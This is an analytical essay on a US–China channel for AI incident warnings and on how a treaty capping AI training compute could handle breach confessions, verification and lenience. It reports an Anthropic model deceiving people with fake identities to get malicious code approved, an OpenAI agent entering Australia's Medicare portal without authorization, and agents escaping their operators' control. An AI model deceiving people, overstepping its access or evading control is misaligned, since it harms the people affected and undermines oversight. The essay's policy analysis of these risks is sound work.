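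Bessent expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, to advance the talks. At the meeting, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Xi also called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks.

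The most specific result concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

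Trump's account was vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The wire reports from Shenzhen add nothing about the incident channel. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November round of talks as due. In his CNBC interview, Bessent also said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. The channel might have been useful for this kind of problem, but he raised it in public.

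### What the governments have not settled

The White House has not said which incidents call for a warning, which agencies will run the channel or what procedure they will follow, according to Arab 48. It also hasn't given a starting date or specified what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Bessent said warnings should be prompt, but he set no deadline. EconoTimes adds that nobody has explained what should happen after an alert.

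The trigger may be the hardest of these to define. Before the September summit, Bessent mentioned the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) behaving uncontrollably and of cyberattacks by groups that belong to neither state. A criminal group could attack both governments, so neither has much reason to hide what it knows. Reporting an uncontrolled agent is more awkward, because the agent may belong to a company in the reporting country.

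Many incidents will also stop short of serious harm. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, it emerged in August that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If the channel is only for incidents that harm the other country, Washington probably did not need to tell Beijing about this one. If it also covers dangerous behaviour that could recur elsewhere, there is a good case for a warning, but the United States would then quite often be reporting the faults of its companies' models to a rival.

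It is also unclear which government would raise an incident first. Bessent's remarks suggest that each would report incidents involving its own country's models. But the affected country might notice first and could use the same channel to ask for an explanation, much as American and Soviet commissioners did in Geneva. The texts published in September allow either approach.

Those texts also lack a rule about publication, which the US–Soviet commission's regulations had. An American official who warns Beijing about a runaway agent must therefore consider that Beijing might make the warning public.

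### Why a warning is not an admission of breach

In an incident warning, one government tells another about something that has happened, or may soon happen, that could hurt the government being warned. Unlike a self-report, the warning need not involve a broken rule. No AI limit binds the United States and China, so neither has a violation to confess yet. The military understanding from Shenzhen comes closest to such a limit, but outsiders know it mainly through Bessent's two versions. Frequent warnings through the channel would therefore be only weak evidence that either government would later admit to breaking a treaty.

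A government could still have a strong reason to warn. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. Kaplow and Shavell's condition can account for this risk. Suppose a warning would do the United States 4 units of harm, and China has a 30 percent chance of discovering the intrusion and tracing it to the United States without a warning. If discovery would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm from silence is 3, and the United States does better to say nothing. If China might retaliate for what it believed was a deliberate attack, discovery could do 20 units of harm. The expected harm from silence would then be 6, and the United States would do better to warn.

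The same fear of retaliation gives a government that attacked deliberately a reason to call the attack an accident. Morse and Pratt found that people are less willing to punish a government that offers an excuse, and "our agent escaped" would be a convenient one. To check that claim, the other side would want the agent's logs and instructions, but these might also reveal what the model can do.

### What each government knows about its own companies

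Each government has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026), Lee and Hedlin argue that AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need.

No U.S. federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some U.S. states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leading AI companies promised the government that they would find and fix safety problems, but they did not promise to report them to a regulator or to meet any deadline. A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report AI incidents, but it cannot make companies use them.

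The American government would also have trouble assessing a report. Its main AI testing centre, in the Commerce Department, has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

China has a different problem. Its internet regulator has required companies to test their models, make them traceable and guard against loss of control, but several agencies share responsibility for oversight, and some of them lack technical staff. Many of the top experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, inspect its internal records or order it to change anything. Lee and Hedlin say that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, but that China still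 has no specialized AI safety agency.

Reporting laws would help least with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After releasing such a model, a company can see much less of how people use it, so the victim may learn of an incident before the developer does. Lee and Hedlin point to a new framework from Z.ai and Concordia that would release some models in stages and hold back the riskiest for review. Developers could then watch the riskier models for longer, though the framework would not create a duty to report incidents.

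Lee and Hedlin are probably right that neither government can rely on hearing about serious incidents. The channel could still be useful before both have passed new laws, because governments also learn of incidents from victims, intelligence agencies and companies that come forward voluntarily. But the Montreal Protocol's deadlines for filing figures make gaps visible, and the channel has no equivalent. If one government sends no AI warnings for a year, the other can't tell whether there were no incidents, whether nobody told that government, or whether it kept quiet.

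### The Medicare disclosure

News of an AI incident can take months to reach the affected government, as a case in Australia shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The prime minister then made the incident public.

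Based on these dates, the Australian government heard about the incident 10 to 15 weeks after it happened, by which time OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 days. Until then, officials could not use OpenAI's information to find out which files the agent had opened, close the gap it had used or warn other agencies. Anyone else who found the gap could have used it too, though the delay may have caused no further harm.

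Much of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. If the company had been required to report within three days of finding out, Australia would have heard at least one week earlier, and perhaps five, but still more than a month after the event. To shorten the delay before discovery, companies would have to watch their agents more closely.

OpenAI's report also differed from a warning by the US government. The company described its own product's behavior and mainly risked lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. It could not speak for other American laboratories or promise that Washington would act on them. The US government could do more about the wider problem, but it would know less about the incident because it would rely on what the company chose to disclose. It would also risk more by reporting to China, which might hold the United States responsible or learn something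 useful about American AI. No AI treaty yet makes governments answerable for their companies' models, as the Montreal Protocol does for illegal factories.

Australia is also an American ally. If the agent had opened files on a Chinese government site, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing, tell Washington or keep quiet. If it had told Washington, American officials would have had to decide whether to pass the news on. Each decision would have taken time, and either could have stopped the news from reaching Beijing.

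In this case the government that received the report made it public. Australians had a strong claim to know about an intrusion into their health insurance system, and the publicity may have alerted people who run similar sites elsewhere. But Beijing could also publish an American warning, perhaps in the middle of a trade dispute. American officials who expected this might send fewer warnings, or leave out details that Chinese engineers would need to protect their networks.

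## What an admission of an AI breach would tell a rival

Suppose the United States and China went beyond warning each other of incidents and agreed to cap the computing power that anyone in either country could use to train a single AI model. A government that admitted a breach of the cap would also tell the other something about what its country is able to do.

### What the rival would learn

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations its chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them set limits, and their strict limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips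 could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, a state would need about 100 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 weeks, and about 100,000 to reach 10²⁷ in the same time.

A state that admitted breaking the higher limit would reveal that it had access to a very large number of advanced chips and that its engineers could make them work together on one model. The rival could infer that the state had a training method it thought worth the risk of discovery and, if the run had finished, that it might already be benefiting from the model. Admitting to breaking the lower limit would reveal much less, since many universities and companies could obtain 100 chips.

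If China admitted a breach, American officials would also want to know where the chips came from. The American think tank IFP already recommends closing gaps in US controls on AI chips, and an admission could strengthen the case for doing so.

A state that is late to phase out a refrigerant, as Israel was, reveals almost nothing of this kind, because other governments already know that any country with a few importers can exceed its limit.

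The size of a training run is an imperfect guide to what the resulting model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could train a "teacher" model above a limit and never release it. The developer would then use it to train a smaller model below the limit, a technique called distillation. A state that confessed to the first run would reveal a model its rival had never seen. But developers can now produce strong models with far less computing power, so a state might have broken the limit because its methods were wasteful. The rival could not tell whether this was the case from the size of the run alone.

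### How far a report should change the rival's estimate

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state can exceed the cap. It expects a state that can exceed the cap to have a 30 percent chance of doing so and reporting it. It expects a state that can't to have a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach by mistake, perhaps through an accounting error like Zambia's.

Among 1,000 such states, 200 would be capable, and 60 of those would report a breach. Eight of the 800 incapable states would also report one. Capable states would therefore make 60 of the 68 reports, so a rival that received a report should raise its estimate that the reporting state is capable from 20 percent to about 88 percent. Of the 932 states that stayed silent, 140 would be capable, so after silence the estimate should fall to about 15 percent.

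A report therefore changes the estimate by 68 percentage points, while silence changes it by only 5. Most capable states also stay silent, either because they comply or because they hide the breach, so silence does little to distinguish them from incapable states. The probabilities are invented, but a report will shift the estimate much more than silence does whenever capable states seldom report and incapable states almost never do.

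### The effect on the decision to confess

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a state confesses when R, the cost of doing so, is less than p × D, the expected cost of silence. If the capability signal adds a further cost, C, the condition becomes

R + C < p × D.

If R is 2 and D is 10, as before, a C of 5 raises the detection probability needed for a confession from 20 to 70 percent. A government that thought it had a 40 percent chance of being discovered would confess to exceeding a refrigerant limit, but not to an AI breach.

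This version assumes that a rival that discovered the breach for itself would learn nothing about the state's capability. In practice it would learn something. If it learned as much as it would from a confession, silence would also risk the cost C, and the condition would be

R + C < p × (D + C).

The state would then confess if p were above about 0.47. The details that a rival could learn only from a confession therefore discourage confessing the most. Satellites may show a rival a new data centre and its power supply, but not how the engineers trained the model.

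### When proof of compliance exposes a state

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a similar problem for arms control in general. In its model, one state may arm in secret, and its rival wants to know whether it has. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspections, surveillance flights or voluntary reporting. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but the rival may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman note that voluntary reports carry this risk too, because they may allow "unintended inferences" about what the state left out.

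An agreement must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the rival is likely enough to detect cheating to make it a bad bet. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the rival can offer for compliance and take away after a breach. G is the state's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Success eventually reveals the programme too, so the state loses S either way.

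If λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1, the rival needs at least a 50 percent chance of detecting the programme when G is 35, and at least a 75 percent chance when G is 45.

The security requirement limits openness. Past some point, the rival learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If inspections reach that point at a 60 percent chance of detection, the two states can reach an agreement in the first example but not in the second. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm. An AI breakthrough could be both quick and valuable, which would raise λ and G and so require closer monitoring.

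Iraq shows how severe the trade-off can be. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

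A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had known about the shortage, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

### Whether the trade-off applies to AI

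In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and found that two properties largely determine how severe the trade-off is: how easily others can tell military from civilian uses, and how many other activities depend on the technology. Nuclear plants can serve either purpose, but they are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's forces and economy, so states have been willing to admit inspectors. States have rarely agreed to limit technologies, such as cyber weapons, that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in this group.

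In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about a narrower ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. They argue that developing it would need enormous data centres, which rivals can already see from space, so verifying the ban need not reveal much more. States could also keep the computers that train superintelligence separate from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run across many sites or use much less computing power.

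*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement closer to the cap imagined here, in which the United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips might serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Records meant to prove compliance could therefore show how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. A rival could also store these records and learn more from them later with better AI.

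Katzke and Futerman are persuasive about data centre buildings, but a computing cap concerns what happens inside them. A satellite can't show whether a data centre was used over the summer to train one forbidden model or to answer millions of customers' questions. To show which, the state would have to provide the kind of records that worry Daley. The trade-off is therefore likely to be mild when a state admits that a large data centre exists, but severe when it explains how the centre has been used.

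A rival might also use an admission to choose targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges this danger for declarations of who owns AI chips, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because an admission identifies the site that matters most at the time. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. If they fear that the rival is close to a decisive advantage, they could attack first.

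The risk of attack gives a state a reason to confess late. While the training run is under way, an attack on the data centre might stop it. Once engineers have finished the model and copied it elsewhere, an attack would achieve much less. But the rival would most want to hear of the breach early, when the state could still abandon the run and had not yet gained anything from the model.

### Why the signal may be less damaging

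Some states might welcome admitting a breach because it would make them look strong. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* lists the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117, among the successful uses of disclosure against the Soviet Union. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a government can show what a weapon does while keeping its technical details secret. It could also announce how well a model performs without explaining how its engineers trained it. For such a state, C in the reporting condition would be negative. If C were −3 and R were 2, the state would gain by confessing even with no risk of discovery.

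Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with strengths it wants to advertise would do so whether or not anyone was monitoring it. But under a computing cap, releasing a model trained in breach of the cap could expose the breach, so confessing might be the easiest way to show off the model. Weaker states would then be tempted to bluff. If incapable states sent false reports with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, a report would raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the state was capable to only 43 percent. The rival would want proof, which might reveal the details that the state hoped to keep secret.

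Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. The United States and China could each respond to the other's forbidden run with one of their own, which makes revealing such a run less attractive.

The rival may also already know most of what an admission would reveal. The 2025 draft treaty estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above its 10²⁴ limit by the middle of that year, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. If a rival was already 95 percent sure that a state could exceed the cap, an admission would raise its estimate only to 99.8 percent. An admission therefore reveals more when rivals have underestimated the state, or when the cap is well above any publicly known model.

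Even a well-informed rival would learn from an admission that the state had used its capability, and perhaps how. The rival might have learned this through its own intelligence anyway, but IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help, which suggests their present methods have gaps.

A confession might show weakness instead. A government could admit that a company had exceeded the cap without permission, or that a model had escaped its operators' control. The rival would be less likely to suspect a deliberate plan, but might conclude that the government could not supervise its own laboratories. The rival might then try to steal the model, or doubt that the government could keep any promise about AI. Like Britain between the wars, the government could lose by revealing how poorly prepared it was. The admission would also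 suggest some strength, since a model that can evade its operators is probably capable.

### Confidential channels between rivals

A confidential channel can keep an admission from the public and from other states. This would limit the pessimism and threat mechanisms, through which news of one breach can encourage others. But if the United States privately admits a breach to China, China still gets a signal about American capabilities, and China is the government most likely to act on it.

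Keeping a confession private would still reduce the state's loss somewhat. In the earlier example, publicity raised R from 2 to 6. With C at 5, the state would lose 11 by confessing publicly, more than the 10 it would lose by being discovered, so it would stay silent even if discovery was certain. It would lose 7 by confessing privately, but 5 of that would come from what the rival learns, which secrecy towards everyone else does not reduce.

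The state could confess to a neutral body instead. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and tell its rival only whether it was complying. But both sides would have to trust this body to report breaches and keep everything else secret. Inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated, so governments have reason to suspect that a rival would learn those secrets anyway.

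## Procedures an AI treaty could adopt

If the United States and China agreed to cap AI training, they would have to decide who to tell about a breach, how much to tell them, and when. Researchers have written a lot about detecting breaches, but much less about what should happen when a state reports one.

### What the 2025 draft treaty provides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. A technical body would run the treaty under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. A state that discovered a training run above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it to the technical body and halt it. The run could resume only with the body's approval.

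The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If either government reported a breach, the other would therefore get the full report. Other parties might hear nothing, because the Council chooses which of them to consult and what to tell them.

A state can also complain about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can ask the technical body to hold closed sessions. After finding a violation, the Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. But the Council decides by consensus, and the rules on voting and disputes don't remove a member's vote in its own case. The United States or China could therefore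 block a surprise inspection of its own sites and, apparently, a finding against itself.

The articles on training, information sharing and disputes don't provide for milder treatment of a state that reports itself, or specify when the public should learn of a breach. A state that takes protective action must publish a statement identifying its targets, so the public might first hear of an illegal training run when a state attacks the data centre.

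One of the draft's definitions could even make self-reporting dangerous. The draft treats unauthorized AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, and credible evidence of such an attempt can justify protective action. A government that reported a training run by one of its companies would be supplying that evidence. Under the draft, protective action is a last resort and must end once the threat has gone, so the government could reduce the danger by halting the run before reporting it. It would still have to convince its rival that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

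### Agencies modelled on nuclear safeguards

Other proposals borrow from nuclear treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the IAEA's combination of inspections, cameras, sampling and satellite images as its model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes the IAEA's procedure for referring states to the UN Security Council. An AI agency that copied this procedure would have trouble with the United States and China, its two most important members, because each can veto Security Council action.

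The IAEA has two features that would suit an AI agency. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the IAEA can report a state over an unresolved suspicion, without first proving a breach. Because the IAEA conducts its own investigations, its findings may also be more credible than those of national intelligence agencies, which hide their methods and serve one government.

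Building such an agency could take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would delay inspections of data centres until a late phase and limit them to the largest clusters. It notes that the IAEA did not agree its standard inspection rules until thirteen years after its founding. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal by Robinson for an initial AI agency by 2028. If an agency founded that year took as long as the IAEA, it would agree its inspection rules in 2041.

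*The Open-Weight Paradox* also comes closest to a rule on lenience. A state would have to correct a first breach and accept closer monitoring. If the breach continued, the agency would suspend the state's certification, which would restrict its connections to the systems the agency governs. But the response depends on how long the breach lasts, so a state that confessed would be treated the same as one that inspectors caught and would gain nothing by coming forward.

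Several verification papers deliberately leave out penalties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does so even though it assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on evading detection. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only the technical means of checking and enforcing compliance, and sets aside institutions as well. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a state makes a declaration, a verifier checks it, and enforcement may follow. This scheme assumes that the state is trying to prove, perhaps falsely, that it has complied, so there is no obvious place for a state that admits a violation.

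### Five designs and one breach

Suppose a government finds that one of its companies has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is three times the limit in the MIRI draft and about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By the draft's figures for chip speed, about 350 H100 chips could train such a model in 100 days. The government did not order the run, and no other state has noticed it.

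As before, a private confession harms the state by 2 units, publicity adds 4, what the rival learns from a full account adds 5, and discovery harms the state by 10. Suppose also that the rival's knowledge adds only 2 if the rival learns of the breach without technical detail. These invented numbers give the following results for five possible procedures.

| Design | What the rival learns | What third states learn | Cost of reporting | The state reports if the chance of discovery is above |
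|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Confidential report | The full report | Nothing | 7 | 70% |
| Immediate public naming | The full report | The full report | 11 | Never reports |
| Staged disclosure with a fixed date | The full report, at once | Nothing, unless the breach remains uncorrected on the date | 7, or 11 if uncorrected | 70%, if it expects to correct the breach in time |
| Publication without technical detail | The breach and its size | The breach and its size | 8 | 80% |
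| Neutral body that holds the detail | Whether the state complies | Whether the state complies | 4 | 40% |

The government can explain privately that the company acted alone, before the rival finds the run and suspects a state project. A confidential report also avoids bad press. But only the rival would see the report and be able to catch a lie. If the government admitted to exceeding the cap by 20 percent when the real figure was 200, journalists and foreign scientists couldn't contradict it. The United States and China would be in roughly this position under the MIRI draft.

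Naming the state immediately does the most to expose a false report, because the company's staff, competitors and outside researchers can all compare the report with what they know. But the state gains only the chance to give its excuse first. Morse and Pratt's experiments suggest that a good excuse helps the state somewhat, but probably not enough to make up for telling everyone how the company trained the model.

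Staged disclosure gives the government time, much as the European torture committee does, but everyone knows the publication date in advance. The inspectors can use that time to compare the report with the company's records, and can publish at once if they catch the government lying. If that doubled the penalty for a discovered lie or concealment to 20, the government would report whenever it put the chance of discovery above 35 percent.

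The treaty would have to define what counts as correcting a breach. A state can bring its refrigerant imports back under a limit the following year, but it can't undo a training run. It could delete the model or let inspectors lock it away, but its engineers would keep what they had learned.

If the government publicly reports the breach without technical detail, it protects the company's methods and still warns other states, which can then ask whether the model is dangerous and whether similar runs are under way elsewhere. But nobody outside the country sees the records, so a lie about the size of the run would probably go undetected until an employee spoke up or inspectors gained access.

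A neutral body could examine the records without passing them on. Its staff could rerun part of the declared training and check that the results matched. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, three of which include this method. In this example, reporting to such a body is the government's least risky option, but only while the verdict stays among the parties. If one of them gave the verdict to the press, the harm from reporting would rise from 4 to 8, the same as for publication without technical detail.

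The body would also need more than two verdicts. If the government has halted the run and deleted the model, "complies" would hide the breach, while "does not comply" would give the government no credit for correcting it. "Broke the cap and has corrected it" would be fairer and reveal little more. The body would need another verdict for cases it couldn't settle, as the IAEA has. A treaty could combine this design with staged disclosure, so that the body kept the technical detail secret permanently but published the fact of an uncorrected breach on a fixed date.

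### Whether anyone would find the run

Every design depends on independent detection, because a government that expects no one to find its breach has little reason to report it. Confidential reporting and publication without detail depend on it most, since few people or none could otherwise check the government's account. Immediate naming also needs it, because states would seldom confess and others would have to discover the breaches. Staged disclosure and a neutral body both allow the records of declared chips to be checked, but neither would reveal an undeclared data centre.

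Current methods would probably miss a run of this size. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. The company needed about a thirtieth of that number. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but hundreds of thousands or even millions of the other 4.5 million have no known owner. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

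The MIRI draft would make clusters harder to hide by requiring states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s and update the list at least every 90 days. A missing update would be easy to notice, but a false one would be hard to detect unless inspectors already had some idea where the chips were.

If the company used declared chips, its records might reveal the run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and to let outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly all limits on AI research need this, because otherwise a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips perform. They think their basic method is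 too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on the cap. If a company with 100,000 H100s could misreport 6 percent of its computing, it could hide 600,000 chip-days over 100 days, about 17 times the roughly 35,000 that the illegal run needs. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a threefold breach would take some 35 million chip-days. Even a company with a million H100s could hide only 6 million in the same period, so the auditors should notice the breach.

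A loose cap is therefore much easier to check than a strict one, although it permits more powerful models. Verification methods may improve. Shih, Song and colleagues discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), but say that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Employees may be the best source of information about a small training run, because an engineer who worked on it knows about it however few chips it used. Five of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include protection for whistleblowers. The MIRI draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting a breach, and would offer them and their families asylum. A defector revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme to the West. But a government can't easily estimate the chance that an employee will talk,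 and it may be too confident that nobody will.

### If the two rivals keep each other's secrets

A confidential arrangement between the United States and China could leave everyone else exposed to a dangerous model. Both governments might keep quiet, as Britain and the United States did about Soviet biological weapons while they had other business with Moscow. The dispute rules in the MIRI draft would not oblige them to tell the other parties.

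Defenders of confidentiality can reply that each rival has good reason to object to the other's illegal training runs, since it would fall behind by tolerating them. They can add that publicity might prompt third states to start their own runs, the danger Carnegie and Carson describe. This reply is reasonable when only one of the two rivals has cheated, but if both have, they can agree to keep quiet about each other's violations.

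A fixed publication date would help if the rivals could not cancel it. When publication needs a vote in a two-member council, either member can block it. If publication were automatic and postponing it required every party's agreement, two governments could not keep a breach secret on their own.

If the company has lost control of its model, or the model can help people make a biological weapon, other states need to know at once, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. A treaty could require an immediate warning about the danger and leave any admission of a breach to the slower procedure. The existing US–China channel for AI incidents could carry such warnings.

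### If the neutral body leaks

A body that held the training records of both countries would be a target for every capable intelligence service. Fear of spying has limited inspections before. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could have helped tell small underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have spied. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

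The treaty body can reduce the risk from spies by holding less confidential information. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and the site would log who had looked at what. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. Daley also describes chips that could let a company prove cryptographically how it had used them without revealing its training methods. These measures would leave less for a spy to steal from the body, but they might also make it slower to detect careful deception.

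Reporting to a body that might leak may still be better for a state than reporting directly to its rival. In the example, the state loses 4 by reporting to the body, or 7 if the rival obtains the full record. If the chance of such a leak is one in three, the expected loss is 5, compared with a certain loss of 7 if the state gives the rival a full confidential report. The comparison is less favourable to the body if it also stores records of lawful training runs, because a leak would then expose far more than one breach.

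### Lenience for states that report themselves

Lenience alone may not be enough to make a state confess. If a silent state has a 40 percent chance of being discovered and would lose 10 units if it were, its expected loss is 4. A full confidential report would lose it 5 through what its rival learns, so it would stay silent even if confessing brought no penalty or embarrassment. With a neutral body, the loss from what the rival learns is only 2, so the state would still do better to confess if embarrassment and a penalty together added less than 2. A treaty therefore has to limit what the rival learns, or make discovery more likely, before a promise of lenience can have much effect.

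The usual objection is that lenience invites breaches, as it can in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If a breach has a 50 percent chance of discovery, a state might face an expected penalty of 5 for staying silent and a penalty of 4 for reporting to the neutral body. The option to report would then make a breach attractive to a state that gains 4.5 from it.

Making the state delete the model would remove some of the gain from the breach, but it could also remove the reason to confess. If the state loses 3 by deleting the model, it loses 7 in total by confessing and only 5 by staying silent, so it will hide the run. The treaty could restore the incentive by punishing concealment more heavily. With a penalty of 20 for a discovered cover-up, the expected loss from silence would be 10. A government that had already broken the cap would then do better to confess and delete the model, and one that stood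 to gain 4.5 from a breach would do better to comply. Lenience should therefore mean punishing confession less than concealment, even if the penalty for confessing is still large.

Someone would have to be able to impose the heavier penalty. The United States and China could each block it in the MIRI draft's Council or in the Security Council, so the threat would mostly come from what the other country might do by itself. That country could, for example, restrict trade or start a forbidden training run of its own, though the training run would make the danger worse.

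If a company breaks the cap without its government's knowledge, the treaty can be lenient to the government and leave the company to national courts, so that the penalty falls on the people who decided to break the rule. The MIRI draft already requires states to punish banned AI research within their borders, and a treaty could extend this duty to illegal training runs. Lenience might lead governments to neglect supervising their companies, so a treaty could limit it to a first breach that the government reports within a few days of finding out.

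A government that secretly ordered the run would also blame a company. Inspectors would want to know who paid for the chips, which officials had visited the site, and whether the company had given the armed forces a copy of the model. If the government refused to let them ask, they would have no basis for blaming the company alone.
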